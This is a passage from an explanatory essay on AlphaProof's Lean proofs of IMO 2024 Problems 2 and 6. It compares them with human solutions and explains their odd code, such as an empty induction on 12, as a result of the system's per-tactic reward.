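The same essay examines AlphaProof's solutions to Problems 2 and 6 but omits its proof of Problem 1, both for brevity and because the best general-purpose reasoning models of the time could also solve this problem, at least in ordinary mathematical prose.

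In Wieser's forum thread, Loreaux admired calls to `nlinarith` that included supporting facts, some with short proofs inside the call. He also noticed the repeated use of `suffices`, a tactic used to state an intermediate claim and show that proving it would be enough. He did not say which of the three proofs he had in mind. The reconstructed argument for Problem 1 fits the `suffices` pattern well, because a proof can state the formula and deduce that α is even before proving the formula by induction. Official solutions usually put the induction first.

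## Problem 2: why does a sound proof about common divisors begin with a pointless induction?

Problem 2 concerns the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, the largest whole number that divides both. The task is to find all positive integers a and b for which this divisor has the same value g for all n from some point N onwards.

The pair (1, 1) works because both numbers are always 2. The hard part is to show that no other pair does. About a third of the contestants got full credit, according to *alphaproof and the imo*.

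### The number ab + 1

The human solutions use remainders on division by M = ab + 1. M has no common factor greater than 1 with a or with b, since any number that divides M and either of them also divides 1.

Euler's theorem, a standard result about remainders, therefore applies. Let φ(M) be the number of whole numbers from 1 to M that have no factor in common with M other than 1. The theorem implies that if the exponent is a multiple of φ(M), then a and b raised to that power both leave remainder 1 when divided by M.

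Take n to be one less than a multiple of φ(M), which mathematicians write as "n is −1 modulo φ(M)". Multiplying the first term by a gives

a(aⁿ + b) = aⁿ⁺¹ + ab.

Since n + 1 is a multiple of φ(M), aⁿ⁺¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by M. So a(aⁿ + b) = aⁿ⁺¹ + ab leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, which is M, and is therefore divisible by M. Because M has no factor in common with a, it must divide aⁿ + b. Swapping a and b shows that it also divides bⁿ + a. Such exponents n can be arbitrarily large, and for large enough n the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is g, so M divides g.

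Now take a large n that is a multiple of φ(M). The constant g still divides aⁿ + b, so M does too. But aⁿ leaves remainder 1 when divided by M, so M divides b + 1. A positive number cannot be a multiple of a larger one, so ab + 1 is at most b + 1, and a must be 1. The same argument with bⁿ + a gives b = 1.

For a = 2 and b = 3, M is 7 and φ(7) is 6. The argument compares n = 5 with n = 6, and the pattern repeats every six steps.

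| n | 2ⁿ + 3 | 3ⁿ + 2 | Greatest common divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 245 | 35 |
| 6 | 67 | 731 | 1 |
| 11 | 2,051 | 177,149 | 7 |
| 12 | 4,099 | 531,443 | 1 |

At n = 5 and n = 11, both terms are multiples of 7. At n = 6 and n = 12, they leave remainders 4 and 3, which are b + 1 and a + 1. However large N is, there are later values of n where 7 divides both terms and others where it does not, so the divisor never settles. (The extra factor of 5 at n = 5 plays no part in the proof.)

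### Where the idea comes from

Everything after the choice of ab + 1 is fairly routine. Chen explains the choice by pretending that n can be −1. The two terms then become fractions:

1/a + b = (ab + 1)/a and 1/b + a = (ab + 1)/b.

At n = −1, the problem's two expressions, aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, become (ab + 1)/a and (ab + 1)/b, which have the same numerator. The problem does not allow n = −1, but by Euler's theorem there are large positive exponents that behave like −1 when only remainders matter. Chen points out that Problem 4 of the 2005 IMO uses the same technique, so a well-prepared contestant could have met it before.

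*alphaproof and the imo* describes a less clever way to arrive at ab + 1. A solver who wants to apply Euler's theorem to both aⁿ and bⁿ needs a number that shares no factor with a or b, and ab + 1 is a natural candidate.

A solver who misses ab + 1 can still get a long way. The first two official solutions in the IMO booklet begin by comparing consecutive terms. For large n, g divides both aⁿ + b and aⁿ⁺¹ + b, so it also divides

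a(aⁿ + b) − (aⁿ⁺¹ + b) = ab − b = b(a − 1).

By symmetry, g divides a(b − 1), and subtracting this from b(a − 1) shows that g divides a − b. A little more algebra shows that g also divides a + b. It therefore divides both 2a and 2b, so g is either the greatest common divisor of a and b or twice that number.

Much of the proof is still missing, although this looks close to a solution. Chen suggests testing candidate ideas on a = 18 and b = 9, whose greatest common divisor is 9. The divisor in the problem is 27 at n = 1 and 9 at n = 2, 3 and 4, as the lemma allows, so a contestant calculating by hand might well conclude that the pair works. It fails, but the prime ab + 1 = 163 does not divide both terms until n = 161.

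The first two official solutions also need ab + 1. Solution 1 divides out the common factor of a and b. The remaining factor of g is at most 2 and must be divisible by ab + 1, so ab + 1 is 2, and a and b are both 1. Solution 2 shows that every prime factor of ab + 1 must divide g, and the lemma then rules out every prime except 2. It finishes by considering remainders on division by 4.

When Chen wrote his notes, nobody seemed to know a solution that avoided ab + 1 or its prime factors. IMOSLLean4's *IMO 2024 N4 (P2)*, another human Lean proof, includes a similar remark about all the solutions its author knew. So if the machine's argument also depends on ab + 1, that is only weak evidence that AlphaProof searched as a person would, because there may be no other practical way to solve the problem.

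### What AlphaProof's proof does

The proof does depend on ab + 1. According to *alphaproof and the imo*, AlphaProof's proof more or less matches the booklet's Solution 3, the two-exponent argument given above. The essay calls this the nicest of the official solutions.

The one conceptual oddity the essay identifies is the order of the steps. AlphaProof first proves that if ab + 1 divides g, then a = b = 1, and only afterwards proves that ab + 1 divides g. The official solution does the reverse. The essay expresses doubt that a person would work out the consequences of a fact before establishing it.

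That seems too strong. Mathematicians often write "it suffices to show that ab + 1 divides g", explain why, and then show it. Someone working backwards from the conclusion would find this order natural. Kevin Lacker, a participant in Wieser's forum thread, made a related guess on the day of the announcement while discussing the frequent use of `suffices`. He thought the system might leave steps in the order it had found them, whereas a human author would rearrange them to run from the hypotheses to the conclusion.

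The essay does not list AlphaProof's exponents, but AlphaProof probably used the two in Solution 3, since each clearly suits one half of its proof. Taking n to be one less than a multiple of φ(ab + 1) shows that ab + 1 divides g, and taking n to be a multiple of φ(ab + 1) then gives a = b = 1. This is not certain, because other exponents would also work. If aⁿ⁺¹ and bⁿ⁺¹ both leave remainder 1 when divided by ab + 1, then n would work for the first half and n + 1 for the second.

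Renshaw's cleaned-up video version of 19 August 2024 is a guide to the mathematics more than to AlphaProof's original code, because an induction on 12 is the kind of step that a cleanup removes. Lean would not detect the change, since it checks only whether the cleaned-up proof is correct, not whether it matches the original.

Twelve days earlier, Martin Dvořák had made a more modest request on the forum, for AlphaProof's authentic proofs with normal spacing and mathematical symbols but no change to their structure. Wieser suggested running the published code through Lean's own formatting tools, which would make the lines easier to read but leave every odd step in place. The essay's author also hoped that a language model could tidy the code, but tried this without good results.

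The same author tested how hard the key idea was for the general-purpose models available before the 2025 IMO. In about a dozen attempts, neither OpenAI's o4-mini-high nor Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem, even in ordinary mathematical prose. The author then suggested working modulo ab + 1 and finding a suitable n for Euler's theorem. Gemini did not seem to use the hint, but o4-mini-high produced a valid proof.

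The essay takes this as evidence that Problem 2 does not require much insight. But the hint contains nearly everything difficult about the problem. The experiment shows that o4-mini-high could do the remaining work, and gives little evidence about how hard it is to think of ab + 1.

### Induction on the number 12

The proof of Problem 2 places its sound argument inside a very strange induction, which Van Doorn described in Wieser's thread. Before introducing a, b or any other variable, the proof starts an induction on the number 12, which the code writes as `(10)+2`, and solves the entire problem in the base case. The induction step is trivial, and the code closes it with the tactic `congr 26`.

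Induction is a way of proving a claim about every whole number. The writer proves the claim for 0, and then proves that whenever it holds for a number k, it also holds for k + 1.

Lean's `induction` tactic does not insist on a variable. It also accepts a fixed number such as 12. Lean looks for that number in the goal, puts a variable k in its place, and asks for the two usual cases. The theorem for Problem 2 says nothing about 12, so there is nothing to replace. The two cases look like this:

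| Case | Extra hypothesis | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | the theorem for Problem 2 |
| k + 1 | the theorem for Problem 2 | the theorem for Problem 2 |

The first case of the induction is the original problem, word for word, and the second is to prove the theorem assuming the theorem is true.

That second case is harmless, though it might look circular, because its hypothesis is available only inside the case itself. The base case has no such hypothesis, so AlphaProof had to prove the theorem there from scratch. Induction then combines "the theorem is true" with "if the theorem is true, then the theorem is true" to give the theorem for every k, including 12. Since the theorem does not mention k, the base case had already proved this.

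The same opening fits on any Lean proof whose goal does not mention the number. Added to the small theorem from the start of this reference, it looks like this:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  induction 10 + 2
  · intro P Q h
    simp [h]
  · assumption
```

The dots mark the two cases. The first contains the original proof unchanged. In the second, `assumption` makes Lean search the available hypotheses for one that matches the goal, and the induction hypothesis does. Deleting the `induction` line and the last line gives back the original proof. Replacing 10 + 2 with 0 or 1,000 would make no difference.

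AlphaProof used `congr 26` instead of `assumption`. A human would normally use `congr` to reduce an equation between two complicated expressions to simpler equations between their parts, and the number limits how many layers deep it may go. But `congr` also checks whether an existing hypothesis already proves the goal. Here one does, so the tactic succeeds without taking anything apart, and the limit of 26 has no effect.

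The induction therefore gives the proof no new hypothesis and no simpler goal. After the first line, all the work on ab + 1 remains to be done in the base case. Van Doorn was amazed that a system taking such "stupid steps" had still managed to reason towards an actual solution. The section on AlphaProof's code discusses several explanations that forum members soon proposed for such steps.

### Would a contestant get full marks for it?

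Van Doorn wondered how the IMO would treat a student who did the same thing, writing "We start by doing induction on (10)+2", giving a full solution as the base case, and then remarking that the induction step is trivial. He thought the student would probably get full marks. He said IMO markers are very forgiving about wrong statements as long as the right ones are also there.

Bhavik Mehta, one of the Lean experts who advised on AlphaProof, replied with a link to an account of how Problem 3 was marked at the same contest. He said some of the attempts in ordinary language were "just as nonsense".

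Lacker agreed about the marks, but for a different reason. "It's not even wrong, it's just weird", he wrote. He considered the proof completely valid and thought people merely disliked seeing a complicated step where a simple one would do. He added that a practical tool for mathematicians might need to aim for more than correctness, or simplify its proofs separately.

Lacker's reason is better. A marker needs to be forgiving when a script contains a false claim, but the induction on 12 contains none. It is closer to unused rough work, which doesn't lose a contestant any marks at the IMO.

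The official judges, who gave AlphaProof full marks, could rely on Lean's check. Someone marking a handwritten script has no such check and must find the argument on the page. One useless induction would hardly get in the way, since it is obviously empty, but dozens of unexplained steps would make a script much harder to mark, even if they were all valid.

### Green's solution in human Lean

Myers's Lean proof is an unusually good comparison for Problem 2 because it uses nearly the same mathematics as AlphaProof's. Myers followed Green's solution from the mark scheme, which AlphaProof's proof also resembles. When AlphaProof's proof appeared in July 2024, the official solutions described Green's solution only in a comment beneath two longer ones. It became Solution 3 in the revised version, which Myers sent for publication on 7 August.

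The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q2* documents Myers's proof. It opens with a plain-language summary that mentions ab + 1 straight away, then breaks the argument into short lemmas named for what they prove. For example, `a_coprime_ab_add_one` proves that a and ab + 1 have no common factor. Another lemma proves that any number dividing both terms at some large enough n also divides g.

Myers also names the two exponents. `large_n` is one less than a multiple of φ(ab + 1), and `large_n_0` is a multiple of φ(ab + 1). Each comes with a proof that it is large enough for the divisor to have reached its constant value. A contestant would write "for sufficiently large n", but Lean requires an actual number.

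Myers's most interesting lemma makes Chen's informal motivation precise. It allows replacing an exponent n with any whole number z, even a negative one, as long as n and z differ by a multiple of φ(ab + 1). Negative exponents make sense here because remainders can have whole-number reciprocals. On division by 7, for example, the reciprocal of 2 is 4, because 2 × 4 = 8 leaves remainder 1.

For a = 2 and b = 3, setting z = −1 makes the first term 4 + 3 = 7 and the second 5 + 2 = 7, because the reciprocals of 2 and 3 modulo 7 are 4 and 5. Setting z = 0 makes the terms 1 + 3 and 1 + 2, neither of which is a multiple of 7. One lemma thus handles both exponents, and "n = −1" can be taken literally.

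IMOSLLean4's proof simplifies a solution by Tintarn, a contributor to the problem-solving forum AoPS. It is similarly brief, using just two consecutive exponents. Chen's own solution uses three. He uses the third to show that ab + 1 divides 2, whereas the other proofs finish by comparing the sizes of ab + 1, a + 1 and b + 1.

Myers's proof and AlphaProof's share their main argument, so the contrast between Myers's named lemmas and AlphaProof's induction on 12 comes almost entirely from how each proof was produced and written, rather than from the mathematics.

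## Problem 6: was the hardest solution a human kind of insight?

AlphaProof's proof of Problem 2 is a familiar argument written in strange code, but in Problem 6 part of the mathematics is strange too. Readers have judged the two halves of this solution very differently. One half is a long case analysis that resembles no standard human solution. The other needs a single well-chosen function, and AlphaProof's choice was probably closely related to the one most people found.

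### Two tasks in one problem

Problem 6 concerns aquaesulian functions f on the rational numbers, for which at least one of two equations holds for every x and y:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Different pairs x and y may satisfy different equations. The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any one such function.

For the easiest examples, f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, the only result is 0. The correct answer is 2. To prove it, the solver must show that no aquaesulian function has more than two results and produce one that has two.

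The word `IsLeast` in the Lean statement requires both. AlphaProof's version of the theorem also requires the set of results to be finite. Without that clause, a function with infinitely many results would have met the bound, because the Lean operation that counts the set assigns size 0 to an infinite set.

### Turning two equations into one relation

Myers's Lean proof, documented in the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q6*, follows the first of the official solutions. Its starting point is easiest to see in the notation of Etienne (2024), in *Anatomy of an FE*, a competition solver's account of working through the problem. ("FE" is short for functional equation.)

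Both equations involve the same two numbers, x + f(y) and f(x) + y. In one equation, f sends the first number to the second, and in the other, f sends the second to the first. If we call two numbers linked when f sends one of them to the other, the condition is that x + f(y) and f(x) + y are linked for every x and y.

Several facts follow quickly.

- **Some numbers stay put.** If y = x, the two linked numbers are the same number, so f leaves x + f(x) unchanged.
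- **f never repeats a value.** Suppose f(a) = f(b). The numbers a + f(b) and f(a) + b are linked, and they equal a + f(a) and b + f(b). Since f leaves both unchanged and also sends one to the other, they must be equal, so a = b.
- **f(0) = 0.** Setting x = 0 in the first fact gives f(f(0)) = f(0). Since f never repeats a value, f(0) = 0.
- **f(−f(x)) = −x.** Putting −f(x) in place of y links x + f(−f(x)) to 0. The only number linked to 0 is 0 itself, so x + f(−f(x)) = 0.

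Replacing x with −x in the last fact gives the identity that Myers's summary singles out as the key observation:

f(−f(−x)) = x.

This explains the odd-looking sum in the problem. The identity says that −f(−x) is the number that f sends to x. Write x′ for that number. Then

f(x) + f(−x) = f(x) − x′,

which is the gap between the number that x goes to and the number that x came from.

### The contradiction

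Suppose two numbers x and y have different nonzero gaps, u and v. Then f sends x′ to x and x to x′ + u, and sends y′ to y and y to y′ + v.

Applying the condition to x′ and y shows that x + y is linked to x′ + y′ + v. Applying it to x and y′ shows that x + y is also linked to x′ + y′ + u. These are two different numbers, and f never repeats a value, so one of them is where x + y goes and the other is where it came from. The labels x and y are interchangeable, so assume that

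f(x + y) = x′ + y′ + v.

One more substitution finishes the proof. By the key identity, f sends −x′ − u to −x. Applying the condition to x + y and −x′ − u therefore links these two numbers:

(x + y) − x = y and (x′ + y′ + v) − x′ − u = y′ + v − u.

But y is linked only to y′ and y′ + v. If y′ + v − u equals y′, then u = v, and if it equals y′ + v, then u = 0. Both contradict the assumption, so there is at most one nonzero gap. Since 0 always occurs, at r = 0, there are at most two results.

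The "or" in the problem threatens to double the number of cases each time a solver uses the condition. The human proof stops this from happening at every step:

| Step | Lemma in Myers's file | What happens to the two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| f leaves x + f(x) unchanged | `apply_apply_add` | They are the same equation |
| f never repeats a value | `eq_of_apply_eq_inl` | They are mirror images |
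| f(−f(x)) = −x | `apply_neg_apply` | Both lead to the same conclusion |
| x + y has two neighbours | `pair_lemma`, `g_two` | Two of the four combinations are impossible, and the other two differ only in labels |
| u = 0 | `u_eq_zero` | One gives u = 0, and the other contradicts u ≠ v |

Myers proves the bound for any commutative group, meaning any system in which addition and subtraction follow the usual rules, and uses the rational numbers only afterwards, so this argument doesn't depend on fractions.

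An even shorter proof exists. Chen gives one that he credits to Abel George Mathew, and it needs only the fact that f never repeats a value. With two misprints corrected, it runs as follows. Suppose that the equation f(s + f(r)) = f(s) + r holds for some s and r. Applying the condition to s + f(r) and −r links s + f(r) + f(−r) to f(s). So either f(r) + f(−r) = 0, or

f(f(s)) = s + f(r) + f(−r).

Now take any a and b whose sums f(a) + f(−a) and f(b) + f(−b) are both nonzero. The supposed equation holds when s and r are both a. It also holds when s = a and r = b, after swapping the names a and b if necessary. So f(f(a)) − a equals both sums, and the sums are equal.

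Only five contestants solved Problem 6, even though this half of the solution fits in a paragraph. A short solution can be hard to find, because the problem doesn't indicate which substitutions to make.

### How AlphaProof proved the bound

The essay *alphaproof and the imo* calls AlphaProof's argument "about as low of a 'low road' as a solution could possibly take". Its author expected to find the usual opening moves for a functional equation, such as proving that f never repeats a value, but did not see them. As far as the author could tell, AlphaProof proves nothing general about f. It repeatedly applies the condition to particular numbers, splitting into cases each time, until it has dealt with every case.

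This description comes from one reader, who hedged it and relied largely on the English comments that Lean experts had added. A line-by-line match between AlphaProof's cases and the human lemmas is unconfirmed. But proving one of those lemmas for a single number shows how a proof can work without the general versions.

The comments in the published proof use facts of the form f(a) = k. Suppose f(a) = k and the goal is to prove f(−k) = −a, which is one instance of f(−f(x)) = −x. Let c = a + f(−k), so the goal is to show c = 0. Putting x = a and y = −k into the problem's condition gives two cases.

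1. In the case f(c) = 0, putting x = y = c gives f(c) = c. Therefore c = 0.
2. In the case f(0) = c, putting x = y = 0 gives f(c) = c, and putting x = y = c gives f(2c) = 2c. Putting x = 0 and y = c then opens two further cases, f(c) = 2c and f(2c) = c. Each contradicts a value already found unless c = 0.

This example is an illustration, not an excerpt from AlphaProof's code. It does not include the general rule that f never repeats a value, and a reader could follow every line without suspecting that rule. The proof has to repeat the whole routine the next time it uses the same fact about a different number.

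So a proof with no general statements about f may still contain special cases of the human lemmas. Finding them would make AlphaProof's argument look less alien, but not much more useful to a mathematician. The essay's author objects that someone who wants to know why the theorem is true learns only that a computer checked a lot of cases and they all worked. Tidying the code might help with the proof of Problem 2, but here it would not explain why the theorem is true.

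In Wieser's forum thread, Jiang took the proof's length as a sign that the search tree must have been enormous. Rute replied that the tree could be much smaller if the system searched for a proof of each case separately. Hubert and colleagues later confirmed that the search works this way. This method is very well suited to a proof with many cases.

The essay suggests that AlphaProof's proof was unilluminating because training rewarded the system just for finishing. The published reward supports part of this explanation. It penalises only the longest branch of a proof, so a hundred short cases score as well as two cases of the same length. This explains why training did not discourage a long case analysis, but not why AlphaProof failed to use lemmas, since a good lemma can also shorten the longest branch.

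### Finding a function with two results

The function in Myers's proof is

h(x) = ⌊x⌋ − {x},

where {x} is the fractional part of x, the amount left over after rounding down. For example, h(2.3) = 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Since {x} = x − ⌊x⌋, the same function can be written as 2⌊x⌋ − x.

The function h leaves whole numbers unchanged, so h(r) + h(−r) = 0 when r is whole. For any other r, the sum is −2. For example, h(0.3) = −0.3 and h(−0.3) = −1 − 0.7 = −1.7. Myers checks that h is aquaesulian using lemmas that describe the whole and fractional parts of h(x).

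It is hard to see where such a function comes from. Etienne found all seven official solutions strange on first reading, "especially the construction", and set out to show how a person might think of it.

Etienne's route starts from the upper bound. The identity f(−f(−x)) = x means that replacing x with −f(x) twice returns x. The simplest operation of this kind subtracts x from a constant, which suggests f(x) = x − c. That fails unless c = 0, because x + f(y) and f(x) + y would both equal x + y − c, and f would have to leave that number unchanged.

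The next idea is to let the constant depend on x, so that f(x) = x − c(x). The facts about f now say two things about c(x):

- The numbers x and c(x) − x must have the same constant.
- The total c(x) + c(f(x)) must always be either 0 or one other fixed number.

Both clues suggest fractional parts, and c(x) = 2{x} satisfies them. For x = 2.3, the constant is 0.6, so f(x) is 1.7. The constant for 1.7 is 1.4, and the two constants add up to 2, as they do for any other number that isn't whole. The resulting function is x − 2{x}, which is h.

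Chen took a different route. He looked at the numbers of the form x + f(x), all of which f leaves unchanged. The problem's condition implies that adding two such numbers gives another one. For f(x) = −x the only such number is 0, and for f(x) = x every rational number is one. A new kind of example needs something in between, and the whole numbers are a natural guess. Setting x + f(x) = ⌊2x⌋ gives

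f(x) = ⌊2x⌋ − x,

which works. Chen remarks that the construction is "far from unique" and that h seems to have been the more popular choice.

Etienne thinks a solver needs some progress on the bound before the construction makes sense, since otherwise the fractional part appears "out of thin air". Chen's route needs only the simplest consequence of the condition, that f leaves x + f(x) unchanged, and a guess at the set of such numbers.

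### AlphaProof's function

The function that AlphaProof used was probably

m(x) = 2⌈x⌉ − x,

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number. Its presence in the released code is unconfirmed, but the calculations below hold regardless.

To check that m is aquaesulian, write x = ⌈x⌉ − s and y = ⌈y⌉ − t, where s and t are at least 0 and less than 1. Then m(x) = ⌈x⌉ + s and m(y) = ⌈y⌉ + t. With N for ⌈x⌉ + ⌈y⌉, the two numbers in the problem's condition are

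x + m(y) = N − (s − t) and m(x) + y = N + (s − t).

If s is at least t, then N − (s − t) rounds up to N, so m sends it to 2N − N + (s − t) = N + (s − t), which is the first equation. If t is larger, swapping s and t in this calculation gives the second equation. In both cases m reflects a number just below N to the same distance above it.

For r = 1/2, the values are m(1/2) = 2 − 1/2 = 3/2 and m(−1/2) = 0 + 1/2 = 1/2, so the sum is 2. For r = 1, they are m(1) = 1 and m(−1) = −1, so the sum is 0. The sum therefore takes at least two values for this function, and by the upper bound it takes exactly two.

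Rounding up is the mirror image of rounding down, since ⌈x⌉ = −⌊−x⌋. It follows that

m(x) = −h(−x).

By the key identity, −h(−x) is also the number that h sends to x. So m undoes h. For example, h sends 2.3 to 1.7, and m sends 1.7 back to 2.3. Anyone who has h and knows the identity can find m without further work.

Chen's function belongs to the same family. If f is aquaesulian, then so is f(kx)/k for any nonzero rational number k, because the factor k cancels from both equations. Applying this to h with k = 2 gives Chen's function, and applying it with k = −1 gives m.

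| Function | Value at 1/3 | Value at −1/3 | Sum | Relation to h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x | −1/3 | −5/3 | −2 | |
| ⌊2x⌋ − x (Chen) | −1/3 | −2/3 | −1 | k = 2 |
| m(x) = 2⌈x⌉ − x | 5/3 | 1/3 | 2 | k = −1 |

If AlphaProof did use m, then its construction contains the same idea as the human ones. Rounding up instead of down is only slight evidence that it did not simply reproduce the most popular human form. The contest problem was new, so AlphaProof had no published solution to copy.

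### Which construction did Gowers praise?

Google DeepMind's announcement quotes Gowers as very impressed that the program could find "a non-obvious construction like this", which he called "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Neither the quotation nor the text around it identifies the construction.

Problem 6 is the natural candidate for a human kind of insight because, of the three problems AlphaProof solved, it is the only one whose solution has to exhibit an unusual object. The examples that satisfy the conditions in Problems 1 and 2 are the even integers and the pair (1, 1), which are obvious.

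However, "construction" could also refer to AlphaGeometry 2's solution to Problem 4, which the announcement also covers and which Gowers also judged. In geometry, "construction" is the ordinary word for adding a point or a line to a diagram. According to the announcement, AlphaGeometry 2 constructed an extra point E, which creates the similar triangles that the proof needs.

The reference to the state of the art makes it less likely that Problem 4 was meant. The first AlphaGeometry already specialised in adding useful points, so another well-chosen point would be less likely to surprise an expert in July 2024. Problem 6 was therefore probably the one meant, but the source does not settle the question.

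If Gowers did mean Problem 6, his praise is compatible with the essay's criticism, because he was impressed by the function and the essay criticises the proof of the upper bound. The essay says almost nothing about the function beyond noting that a solver has to produce one.

Hubert and colleagues present the whole proof of Problem 6 as evidence that AlphaProof can handle problems "renowned for their difficulty and requirement for novel insights". They point to how few contestants solved it, but that measures difficulty for people. AlphaProof has different strengths. With test-time training, it solved 72.6% of the algebra problems in the team's collection of past Olympiad problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. Problem 6 is an algebra problem with a great many substitutions to try, which suits a program better than a student with limited time.

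### Would a search through simple formulas find it?

A small experiment shows how little it takes to find m once someone has decided where to look. Consider every formula of the form

f(x) = px + q⌈x⌉,

where p and q are whole numbers from −3 to 3. There are 49 of them. The simplest test is to set y = x, which requires f to leave x + f(x) unchanged.

At x = 1, this test eliminates every formula except the 12 with p + q equal to 1 or −1. At x = 1/10, it eliminates nine more. For example, the formula x − 2⌈x⌉ sends 1/10 to −1.9. To pass the test, it would then have to send −1.8 to itself, but it sends −1.8 to 0.2.

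Three formulas pass both tests: x, −x and 2⌈x⌉ − x. The first two give only one result. The third is m, and the short calculation with s and t proves that it works.

A contestant could do all this on one sheet of paper, without knowing the key identity or anything else about the upper bound. So the bound is not strictly necessary for finding the construction, although Etienne is surely right that it makes the function easier to understand. Finding a suitable function is also easier because changing k gives infinitely many that work, including several with equally short formulas.

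The experiment leaves out the decision to try rounding. Polynomials are the obvious formulas to test, but they don't help. If f is a polynomial of degree d, then f(−f(−x)) has degree d², and by the key identity it equals x. So d must be 1, and checking the straight-line formulas leaves only x and −x. A solver has to give up on smooth formulas and think of a function with jumps. That change of direction deserves to be called an insight, if anything in this half of the problem does.

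Trying a function that rounds numbers is a modest insight for a trained contestant. Such functions are standard material at the Olympiad, and Problem 1 of the same contest is about the floor function. The prover network had trained on Mathlib, which defines `Int.floor` and `Int.ceil`, so it would plausibly rank a formula such as 2⌈x⌉ − x among its more promising suggestions for an unknown function on the rational numbers.

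AlphaProof's task was harder than the 49-formula experiment in one respect. A tactic that supplies a function generally has to supply the whole formula at once. A nearly correct formula produces a false goal, which the search may spend a long time on before moving on. Lean does not indicate that replacing a 3 with a 2 would fix the formula. A person doing the same trials can see how a formula fails and adjust it.

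Only a function with at least two results can disprove the candidate answer 1, so the record of the ten-minute elimination stage could help show how hard the function was for AlphaProof to find. If AlphaProof disproved 1 at that stage, it found a suitable function quickly, before any special training on Problem 6. If it failed, the days of training that followed probably helped it find the function. Hubert and colleagues do not report whether 1 was among the few candidates that AlphaProof disproved for this problem.

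## Why does the code look so unlike human Lean?

Problem 6 is about sums such as f(a) + f(−a). If the function's name is u, a person writing Lean would type the second term as `u (-a)`. Van Doorn found that AlphaProof had typed this instead:

```
(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))
```

Both versions mean the same thing in Lean. Van Doorn posted the example in Wieser's forum thread, about twenty minutes after calling the proofs "incredibly ugly".

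At first, readers could only guess at the causes. Google DeepMind (2024) had announced that AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean and learned from each one it found, but gave few other details. The *Nature* article later provided enough detail to test the guesses. AlphaProof's training penalized it for each tactic but not for the symbols inside a tactic, which encouraged crowded lines and did little to discourage clutter.

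### What readers noticed

The symbols around −a have ordinary uses that don't apply here. `<|` applies a function to everything on its right, which normally saves a pair of brackets, but the brackets are still present. `@` lets the writer fill in details that Lean would otherwise work out, but there are none to fill in. `↑` converts a number from one type to another, such as from an integer to a real number, but a is already a rational number. Van Doorn remarked that the first `@` did nothing and the second "definitely" did nothing.

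He was also baffled by a dot in the middle of a function definition:

```
useλy . x=>y.rec λS p=>?_
```

The symbol `λ` begins a function, and `=>` separates its inputs from its result. Van Doorn asked what a dot could mean among the inputs, and Wieser replied that he had recently asked the forum the same question. Van Doorn then remembered that Lean often treats a full stop as a centred dot, which can stand for an unnamed input, so `(· + 1)` is the function that adds 1. Nobody in the thread explained what the dot does in this line. In the rest of the line, `y.rec` takes y apart, S and p name the pieces, and `?_` leaves the remaining work as a new goal. A person would usually spread these steps over several lines.

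Loreaux noticed the expression `(x:)`, which he had not known was valid. A colon inside brackets normally introduces a type, so `(2 : ℝ)` is the real number 2. When nothing follows the colon, Lean works out the type from the expression alone. One proof in the supplement to Hubert and colleagues also uses this syntax, in `(by assumption:)`.

Loreaux thought the repeated `suffices` might help because it gives Lean more information to work with. To prove a² > 0, for example, someone can write `suffices h : a ≠ 0`. They then have to prove that a² > 0, using h if needed, and that a is not 0.

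Loreaux was most impressed by the complexity of single tactic calls, above all the `nlinarith` calls with short proofs inside them. Some of those proofs use `norm_cast`, a tactic that converts statements from one type of number to another.

A proof in the supplement shows how much mathematics such a call can contain. Problem B5 of the 2018 Putnam competition reduces, in its final stage, to showing that

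pu² + suv + rv² > 0,

given that r > 0, 4pr > s² and u ≠ 0. AlphaProof calls `nlinarith` with two hints. One mentions the square of 2rv + su. The other is the fact u² > 0, which the code derives on the spot from u ≠ 0. The hints work because of the identity

4r(pu² + suv + rv²) = (2rv + su)² + (4pr − s²)u².

On the right, the first term is at least 0 and the second is positive. Since 4r is also positive, the expression in brackets on the left must be positive. This is the school method of completing the square. AlphaProof supplied the square, and `nlinarith` found the multiplications that finish the argument. A reader who doesn't recognise the square sees only a long line of symbols.

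Van Doorn's verdict and Loreaux's admiration are therefore compatible. Van Doorn called the result "really impressive" before he complained about the code. Humans wrote the awkward problem statements, but all the oddities above are in tactics that AlphaProof wrote.

### What the network reads and writes

In October 2024 Rute wondered whether the prover network received the whole history of a proof each time it generated a step. According to Hubert and colleagues, it receives only the current goal and hypotheses, as Lean prints them.

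Clutter in one tactic does not make the next any harder for the prover network to find, because the network never has to reread what it wrote. Once Lean has processed `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))`, it prints the expression in its own standard form, `u (-a)`, so the network's next input is clean. A human author who writes an unreadable line has to read it again while working on the next one.

According to the supplement, the network could read up to 1,024 tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model processes) and write up to 256 in its first stage of training. The output limit was 64 tokens when it trained on human-written Lean. The human examples contain about 5 million tokens of tactics in 300,000 pairs, or roughly 17 tokens per tactic, so a limit of 64 would leave room for a tactic nearly four times as long as the human average.

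The supplement lists no separate token limit for reinforcement learning. Some of its sample proofs contain tactics that look longer than 64 tokens, so the limit may have been higher during that stage.

### A charge for each tactic

Less than ten minutes after Van Doorn's complaint, Adam Topaz asked whether the system should get extra rewards for shorter proofs. Lacker doubted that it did, since the IMO gives no extra points for brevity. In fact, the system received a reward of −1 for each tactic, counted only along the longest branch.

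The small theorem from the start of this reference, that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", shows what this rewards. Lean accepts all three of these proofs:

| Proof | Tactics | Longest branch | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `intro P Q h`, `constructor`, `exact h.2`, `exact h.1` | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| `intro P Q h`, `simp [h]` | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| `exact fun P Q h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩` | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The last version puts the whole argument into one expression and gets the best score. That is also good human style for a theorem this small, but for a harder theorem the same preference produces lines that few people would want to read.

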